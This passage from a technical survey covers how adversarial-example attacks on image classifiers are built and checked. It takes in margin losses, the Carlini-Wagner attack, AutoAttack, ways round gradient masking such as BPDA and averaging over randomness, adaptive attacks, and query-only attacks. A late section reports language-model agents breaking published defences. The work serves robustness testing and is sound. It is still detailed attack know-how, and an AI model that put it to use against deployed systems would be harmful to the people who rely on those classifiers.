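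Designers can produce this effect unintentionally, as happened with defensive distillation, an early defence. Croce and Hein showed that the scale of the logits alone was responsible in one case. They took a published CIFAR-10 network on which PGD was ineffective and divided its logits by a constant. This didn't change any of the network's decisions, but PGD then estimated its robustness much more accurately.

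A margin loss avoids the problem by leaving out the softmax. The simplest version, which Croce and Hein call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The gradient of this loss is $\nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y$, which doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. The loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. For the cat photograph, it is −1 before the rescaling and −200 after.

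Croce and Hein wanted a loss that such rescaling would not affect at all. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{L_{\text{CW}}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The cat photograph scores −1/4 before and after the rescaling. The formula requires at least three classes, so it can't be used on a yes-or-no classifier such as a spam filter.

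Croce and Hein's averages over the 43 networks show how much each choice contributes:

| Average robust accuracy (lower means a stronger attack) | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best fixed setting | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss lowers average accuracy under attack by more than 4 points, while automatic step sizes lower it by only 1 to 2 points. The difference between attacks can be much larger on a single network. One network with 93.52% accuracy on unaltered images kept 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 0.49% under APGD with DLR and five restarts. The CW and DLR losses usually perform about equally well, but on individual networks CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

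Researchers disagree about whether to measure the margin in logits or in probabilities. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested seven losses on 1,000 MNIST examples with randomly chosen target classes. The logit margin succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but with changes about 25% larger. The probability margin succeeded only 44% of the time.

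In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the probability margin, $p_{\max} - p_y$, consistently outperformed other losses on 29 highly ranked robust networks. They show that its gradient combines two cross-entropy gradients, one weighted by $p_y$ that lowers the true class's probability and one weighted by $p_{\max}$ that raises the probability of the strongest wrong class.

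The two results are probably compatible. When $p_y$ is close to one, the gradient that lowers the true class vanishes, and the gradient that raises the wrong class gets almost no weight because $p_{\max}$ is close to zero, so their mixture vanishes too. Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks, which tend to be very confident, while networks trained on attacked images tend to be less confident. A tester with an unfamiliar model should therefore run at least one attack with a logit-based loss.

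### Finding the smallest successful change

PGD searches for an adversarial example within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that gives the input a chosen label $t$. Like Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, they replaced the hard requirement that the label be $t$ with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

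With κ = 0, the penalty is positive while another class leads and zero once the target class does. The optimiser then only reduces the size of the change. A larger κ makes the optimiser keep increasing the target's lead until it reaches κ, so the network misclassifies the input with more confidence.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can confuse optimisers that rely on their own previous steps, so Carlini and Wagner optimised a new variable $w$ instead of δ:

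$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid image and the attacker can use any standard optimiser. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which reached equally good solutions faster than plain gradient descent.

The constant $c$ controls how heavily the objective penalises failing to reach the target. If $c$ is too low, leaving the image almost unchanged minimises the objective. If it is too high, the optimiser moves towards the target too quickly and ends with a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes.

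Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. They lower $c$ after a success and raise it after a failure, halving the remaining range each time. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they found for any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%. When comparing losses, they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of $c$, or 200,000 steps per example. This was more than they needed, since Adam usually came close to its final result within 1,000 steps.

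This method doesn't carry over directly to the ℓ∞ norm, because the norm's gradient involves only the largest change. When the optimiser reduces that change, another becomes the largest, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

They compared their attack with gradient-sign attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, letting each attack change the images as much as it needed. FGSM reached the target class for 2% of the images. The iterative version reached it for 99%, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.01 (about 2.5 levels out of 255). Their own attack reached it for every image, with an average of 0.006 (about 1.5 levels). Changes this small may not survive rounding to whole levels, so they rounded every image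 before counting it as a success. Where rounding undid the attack, they adjusted single pixels until it worked again.

On CIFAR-10 the difference almost disappeared. The average change was 0.013 for their attack and 0.014 for the iterative one, which was about ten times as fast. PGD is therefore usually more practical for a fixed ℓ∞ budget. However, an attack that finds the smallest change lets the tester estimate robust accuracy at every budget ε from one set of runs, by counting the images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε.

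### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defence have little incentive to find the settings that break it. Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines sometimes tested their defences badly. They blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning, and built AutoAttack to provide one. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | How it searches | Amount of work per image |
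|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the true class | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Pushes the image towards one wrong class at a time | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Targeted FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a chosen class | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 tries |

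An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The four together can be stronger than the best single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 35.93% and FAB reduced it to 35.41%, but all four attacks together reduced it to 34.22%.

The combination also guards against one method failing completely. Across the networks in the study, cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points worse than the best attack, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59, while targeted DLR was never more than 12 points worse. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the strongest component on most of the MNIST networks, so a gradient attack isn't always the best choice even for a white-box attacker, who can run both kinds.

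Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. One MNIST network fell from 64.25% to zero, and a CIFAR-10 network from 66.9% to 26.93%. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not ones this large.

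AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 score of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 3 percentage points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. This supports their conjecture about PGD for that network, but clearly not for every network.

Only one network's robust accuracy didn't fall under AutoAttack. Its published figure was 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Its designers had tested it with a variant of PGD, using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image. A PGD variant can therefore match AutoAttack, but it needs far more computation.

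For networks with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. The scores fell by more than 10 points in 7 of 9 cases. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but don't claim it is the strongest attack possible.

### What evaluators use now

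AutoAttack remains the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic convergence checks.

Many evaluators run only part of AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, reduces the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on the public ranking. A reduced test is acceptable for comparing networks if all of them are tested the same way, but its scores shouldn't be compared with scores from the full test when the two are close.

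AutoAttack is too strong for some studies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, uses a simpler attack because AutoAttack reduces nearly every network without robust training to below 10% accuracy. A weaker attack can distinguish between such networks, but its scores are a poor measure of their worst-case accuracy.

Several newer attacks do improve on AutoAttack, mainly in speed. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, focus on the choice of target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the easiest one to reach may not be among the nine. MALT ranks the 100 leading candidates by the size of

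$$\frac{z_j - z_y}{\|\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\|}$$

and attacks the nine with the smallest values. The numerator is how far class $j$ trails, and the denominator is how fast the attacker can close the gap. A class that trails by 3 points but gains 3 per unit of distance is easier to reach than one that trails by 2 and gains 1. In two of their ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed while MALT succeeded with the classes that had the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

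Melamed and colleagues report that MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on some others, in a fifth of the time. But the extra successes are few. RobustBench lists MALT's results as the best known for two CIFAR-100 networks, where it lowered robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% and from 38.83% to 38.77%, a difference of one image and six images on a test set of 10,000.

Xie and colleagues combine the probability margin with a two-stage schedule. For the first 25 of 100 steps, the attack either raises the probability of the strongest wrong class or lowers that of the true class. For the remaining steps, it optimizes the difference between the two probabilities. The researchers needed a fast attack to test networks on a million images, and they note that running AutoAttack often takes longer than training the network.

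Claims that a new attack is the best deserve some suspicion. *AttackBench* (2024) points out that researchers usually compare their own attack with older ones under different settings and numbers of passes. It also found faults in published code that made many attacks weaker or stopped them from running. To make the comparison fairer, it gives every attack the same maximum number of passes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that it then scores each attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest found by any tested attack. Those may still be much larger than the smallest possible.

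Attacks tailored to a particular defence have lowered measured robustness much more than better general-purpose attacks have. In April 2026, 16 of the 99 entries in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking had a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score. The gap was under 0.4 percentage points for 12 of them and between 2.2 and 11.1 points for the other four, which all had unusual components that interfere with ordinary gradients or call for a different mix of attacks. One of these four would have led the ranking with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack that accounted for its unusual component reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, behind a conventional network with 73.71%.

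For a conventional network, a tester can run AutoAttack or one of its faster successors and expect similar scores. If the network is unusual, the tester's time is better spent designing an attack for it than choosing among general-purpose ones.

### Counting the cost

Suppose a tester runs PGD with 100 steps and 5 restarts on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The attack takes

$$100 \times 5 \times 10{,}000 = 5{,}000{,}000$$

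forward-backward passes, or 10 million local passes if forward and backward ones count separately. On a graphics card that runs 5,000 local passes per second, this takes about 33 minutes.

AutoAttack needs more passes per image, which Melamed and colleagues count as 7,827 forward and 1,900 backward, or about 97 million in total for the whole test set. More than half of these are from Square Attack, which uses only forward passes. The real number is lower because the tester can skip images the network already misclassifies and stop working on an image once an attack succeeds. For the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein's success rates imply at most about 44 million passes, or two and a half hours on the same card. Robust networks take the longest to test because every image that survives goes through all four attacks.

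The victim sees none of these passes, only the finished images that the attacker submits.

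## Checking that the attack has not failed unnoticed

When an attack finds few adversarial examples, the model may be robust or the attack may be broken, and the result looks the same either way. Attacks usually break because of gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist within the budget but the gradient doesn't lead the attacker to them. In the 2013 experiments with PDF files, for example, gradient descent stopped where the network's score was nearly flat. PGD also fails on a network with greatly enlarged logits, because the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

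### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced. The designers train a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again at a high temperature such as $T = 100$. To give confident answers during training, it has to make its logits about $T$ times larger than usual. It is then deployed at $T = 1$, which does not scale them back down.

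The defence seemed to work very well. The 2015 paper reports that an attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another. It also reports that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and describes this as lower sensitivity to changes in the input. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reports that FGSM's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

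The gradients were tiny only because the logits were so large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the network to assign their chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images. The attack in their later paper on evaluating robustness used a loss based on the logits and succeeded on every image.

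The size of the changes is more informative than the 100% success rate, which is not strong evidence by itself because this attack may change an image by any amount. With random target classes on MNIST, the average ℓ2 change was 2.2 for distilled networks and 1.76 for ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60 and 0.33. Distillation may therefore have made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat harder to attack, but a change of 0.60, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, alters each by less than 3 levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change. Raising the temperature had stopped the older attacks without making the network more robust.

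### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can deprive an attacker of a useful gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative or because rounding errors spoil the calculation, as in distillation. Stochastic gradients change with the defence's random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use when they are propagated back through a very long computation.

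Rounding the input is a simple way to shatter a gradient. Suppose the logistic regression model from the worked example of FGSM now rounds each of its four inputs to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change to an input no longer affects the score, so the input gradient is exactly zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. But the perturbation from the original example still works, because it moves each input by 0.1 to a multiple of 0.1. Rounding doesn't alter these values, so the score still falls from 0.5 to −0.3.

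To recover such an attack, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the forward pass through the real defence, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences process the image with a function $g$ that is meant to leave it nearly unchanged, and then pass it to an ordinary classifier $f$. The simplest stand-in for $g$ is the identity function, whose derivative is one:

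$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker processes the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the undefended classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change $\hat{x}$. In the rounding example, the attacker gets the same gradient as before the designers added rounding.

Some defences need a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones that records which thresholds the value exceeds, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the $k$-th digit, Athalye and colleagues used

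$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/10,\; 0),\; 1\big)$$

which rises steadily once $x$ passes the threshold. The designers' own attack had left the network with 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images, and reported 80%. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

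In Athalye and colleagues' experiments, using the stand-in on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless, presumably because it then targets a different model. Even when BPDA works, its gradients are only approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) also warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that BPDA does not work for all non-differentiable functions, because the step it approximates must already be almost differentiable.

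### Averaging over randomness

If a defence makes random choices, the gradient for one set of choices may be a poor guide to the next. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off some of a network's units each time it classifies an image. Its original evaluation used an attack with a single gradient step.

The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If $f_r(x)$ is the classifier's output when its random choices are $r$, then

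$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of 25 draws has the right sign 84% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98%. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network defended by activation pruning to 0%, at a budget of 0.031, by averaging only 10 draws per step and fixing a numerical fault. Averaging over draws also broke the defence that resizes and pads images at random.

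Averaging can also help against a network with no randomness but a very jagged loss. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which activations are kept, so the gradient at one point is useless a short distance away. The designers intended this to hinder gradient attacks, and reported 50.0% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps.

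That attack takes 2 million forward and 2 million backward passes per image. On a graphics card that runs 5,000 passes per second, it would take about 13 minutes, which is practical for an offline attacker.

### Gradients lost in long computations

Some defences run an optimisation or a generative model before they classify anything, and an attacker who differentiates through the whole procedure has to go back through every step. If each of 200 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10⁶⁰, and 32-bit arithmetic will normally round it to zero. If each step doubles the gradient instead, it becomes too large to represent.

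Defense-GAN is an example. It uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. To classify an image, the defence searches by gradient descent for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ closest to the image, and then classifies $G(z)$ instead. Its designers attacked it by differentiating through this search. They fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the changes to the image.

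Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by changing variables. They looked for a $z$ for which $G(z)$ was close to the original image but mislabelled by the classifier, so each gradient passed through the generator only once. They found such images with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a network with no defence. If Defense-GAN's search were perfect, it would leave these images unchanged and the classifier would mislabel them. The real search is imperfect and alters them slightly, which was enough to undo the attack. When they used BPDA against the real version, their attack succeeded 45% of the time.

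Newer defences have similar problems. Diffusion purification uses a generative model to clean an image in many small steps before classification. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, Kassis and colleagues found that standard ways of differentiating through these steps gave incorrect gradients.

### Seven of nine defences

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients:

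| What the defence does | Main cause of masking | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes colours as zeros and ones | Shattered | 0% |
| Compresses, crops or reassembles the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Flags inputs by their distance from other inputs | Shattered | 5% |
| Switches off units at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Redraws the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
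| Replaces the image with a generator's output (Defense-GAN) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

The figures are for the defences without adversarial training, on different datasets and with different budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. It is slightly unfair to include the method that flags inputs by distance, because its creators said they didn't intend it as a defence.

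The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for them. Adversarial training has held up since, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and does not protect against other kinds of changes.

### Warning signs

A tester can often notice masking before knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur if the attack works properly.

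One sign of an unnoticed failure is that a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one. The many-step attack recomputes the gradient along the way, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck near the start, at a point that a single long step jumps over.

A black-box attack that beats the white-box one is also suspicious, since a white-box attacker could run the same black-box attack. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reports that its defended network kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on images made by attacking a different network. The white-box attack was therefore missing adversarial examples.

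A third test removes the limit on the perturbation. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier can't tell these images apart, so with ten equally common classes its average accuracy can't exceed 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, and accuracy should fall to zero. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence based on error-correcting codes that reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Its code took logarithms and exponentials in an order that made the gradients numerically unstable, although its designers had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

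A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that it sometimes did for networks trained on images from paper ballots. Other networks in the study had zero gradients because training had pushed their output probabilities to exactly 0 and 1. Nobody had designed these networks to resist attack. A modified loss solved the problem of zero gradients.

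If random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack has probably failed, because random changes are much less effective. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points per image. But random search can also succeed because a randomised classifier sometimes mislabels unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one such digit classifier's accuracy below 50% with a few thousand random changes per image, then discovered that it mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same digit 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong label.

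Testers can also check the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence, compares the slope that the gradient predicts in a random direction $v$ with the slope measured by changing the input slightly:

$$v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x) \;\approx\; \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

If the two differ, the gradient is wrong or valid only over a very short distance. But they can also agree when the gradient is useless. When inputs are rounded, for example, both are zero for small enough η, so the tester must also check that the gradient isn't vanishingly small, as *DRIFT* does. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses a simpler control on a defence that compresses images, replacing the defence's gradient with random noise. The attack worked about as well as before, so the gradient had contributed almost nothing.

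These checks are still common. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses some of them to argue that a new defence does not rely on masked gradients. Passing them is necessary but not sufficient to show that an attack has not failed, because the attack can follow an accurate gradient of the wrong loss.

### Designing the attack for the defence

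By 2020 designers tested nearly all new defences against an adaptive attack, meaning one built for that particular defence, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke or weakened all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. Many of the designers had reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

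One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that rejects an image if random noise changes its logits too much. Its designers averaged over the noise with EOT in their attacks and reported that the detector caught 71.4% of them at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in these results. But the detector could recognise both the images PGD produces, which the classifier is unusually confident about, and those from attacks that minimise the change, which are so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label.

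Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and altered $x$ until its logits matched:

$$\min_{x'} \; \big\|z(x') - z(x_t)\big\|_2^2$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the images and rated them less suspicious than ordinary photographs.

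In another case, the designers' attack had the wrong goal. The defence scores an image with a separate detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The designers tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and tried to raise its score above all the others. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. The break was only partial, and they thought a better attack was unlikely to reduce accuracy much further, because the defence was simple and extra steps and restarts had hardly helped.

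Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Withstanding a long list of standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the attacks are variations on PGD, and this holds even when the attacker has full access to the model. The paper that introduced the k-winners-take-all defence reported 50.0% accuracy under gradient attacks run with full knowledge of the weights. Tramèr and colleagues had the same access and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%, because they first worked out why the gradient was failing. A white-box test is the strongest kind of test only if the tester uses the access in this way.

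### Automatic checks

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned much of this advice into a program that monitors an attack and looks for six faults:

| Fault | How the program detects it | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or the calculation returns an error | BPDA |
| Noisy loss | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
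| Discarded success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final one didn't | Return the best point |
| Stopping too early | The best loss was still improving in the last 10 steps | More or longer steps |
| Attacking a simplified model | The image fools the simplified model but not the full defence | Include the whole defence |
| Getting stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

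The PGD implementations in the four most popular attack libraries could discard a successful attack, because they returned the last point they reached even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences whose original tests were flawed, with 100 images each. Fixing the tests reduced accuracy under attack from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 48% to 0% for an ensemble that its designers had attacked with only 10 steps, and from 74% to 1% for a defence based on JPEG compression. For a k-winners-take-all network, accuracy fell from 67% to 9%, and the indicators correctly showed that the attack could still improve.

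Pintor and colleagues also tested six well-regarded robust networks, most of them from RobustBench, and found that attacks with an unlimited budget failed on at least 2 of 10 images for each network. They conclude that these networks' scores are unreliable. This may be too harsh, because later attacks have lowered the scores of most networks on RobustBench only slightly or not at all. An attack that gets stuck with an unlimited budget may therefore still give a reasonable estimate at a budget of 8/255. The indicators are better at finding faults than at showing how much each one matters. Pintor and colleagues note that an attack that triggers none of the indicators could still be weaker than another.

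### AI systems as testers

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence adequately, because a person has to design each adaptive attack. AI agents that read code and write new attacks have since weakened that argument.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested how well language-model agents could break 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack defences. Several agents together broke 87% of the simplified defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they highlight, broke 79% and 30%, respectively.

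An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble. It got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. When masked gradients made PGD fail, the agent never found the right fix. It also broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because it kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the age and complexity of the code, not from the defences. Breaking a defence in this benchmark doesn't always refute it, since the researchers may have run a simplified version or chosen poor settings.

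These models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Later work on language models suggests rapid progress. *Claudini* (2026) found that agents could devise white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones, mostly by recombining and tuning existing methods. It proposes that testing a defence should include, at a minimum, this kind of automated search. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants could also find weaknesses in defences by reading their code.

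This is a sensible minimum for image classifiers too. An agent costs far less than an expert's time (about $0.50 to $4 per defence in the earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*), and anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered images through the model.

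## Comparing with attackers who have no gradient

Researchers often describe the white-box attacker as the strongest. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which compares attacks on models for tabular data, states that white-box attacks "pose the most severe threat" because full knowledge lets the attacker compute exact gradients. Carlini and colleagues give a different reason, that white-box attacks are a "strict super-set" of black-box ones. This almost follows from logic alone, because an attacker who has the model can also run black-box attacks on it. How much exact gradients help depends on the model and the algorithm, so researchers have to measure it in experiments.

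### Simulating the weaker attacker

A black-box attacker follows some procedure for choosing queries, reading the answers and settling on a final image. Someone with an exact copy of the model can run the same procedure on the copy. Each query becomes a forward pass that returns the same answer, so the procedure ends with the same image. Let $B$ be the set of attacks that need only queries, $W$ the set of attacks open to someone who has the model, and $S(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$. Every attack in $B$ is also in $W$, so

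$$\max_{a \in W} S(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in B} S(a)$$

The same goes for attacks that use a surrogate model, because the white-box attacker can train a surrogate too.

The argument holds only if the copy matches the deployed system, including the defence and any resizing or compression before the image reaches the network. An out-of-date copy may be less useful to an attacker than queries to the live system. Both attackers must also have the same perturbation budget, and the one with the copy needs enough local passes to run the simulation, which an offline attacker has by definition.

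Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks should perform "strictly better" than black-box attacks, which is slightly too strong. If a query attack already fools an undefended network on every image, full access can't raise the success rate.

A more serious limit is that the inequality compares the best attack in each set, and nobody knows which attacks those are. It therefore doesn't imply that PGD beats any particular black-box attack. The attacks that testers run give only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. He and colleagues say that white-box attacks provide an upper bound, which is true only of the best possible attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest on every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model.

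Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, tested an attack that uses only the model's scores. They ran it on two robust MNIST networks that many researchers had already attacked, mostly with white-box methods and with no limit on computation. It reduced accuracy to 92.58% on one network, below the best white-box result of 93.33%, and to 88.25% on the other, slightly above the best white-box result there of 88.13%. The difference was much larger when they used ℓ2 perturbations against a network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, where masked gradients make PGD less effective. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy and Square Attack left 16.7%.

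These results are consistent with the containment argument, because anyone with the weights could also have run Square Attack. The record-breaking runs were practical only for someone with a copy of the model, because they allowed 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per digit. At 5,000 passes per second, a local machine can run a million queries in just over three minutes, but few services would accept that many queries about the same digit.

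The containment argument helps a tester only if they also run some black-box attacks on the copy, as AutoAttack does with Square Attack.

### The price of a gradient

A typical ImageNet classifier takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. An attacker with the model gets the slope of the loss for all of them from one forward and one backward pass. An attacker who can only send images and read scores can measure the slopes one at a time, by raising a value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the two losses:

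$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector that changes only the $i$-th value, and $h$ is a small number. This method, called central differences, needs two queries per value, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries. At one query per second, one gradient takes three and a half days, and PGD with 100 steps would take almost a year for one image. The method can also fail completely if the service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, because a slight change to one value will usually leave the answer the same, and the estimated slope will be zero.

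Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made this approach usable. They calculated that estimating one gradient for the larger images that Inception v3 takes would require 536,406 queries. To avoid this, they estimated the slopes for a single value, or a small batch of values, and updated those values immediately. They also searched over smaller versions of the perturbation and concentrated on the pixels that seemed to matter most. They report that the attack was about as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, though it still needed very many queries on large images.

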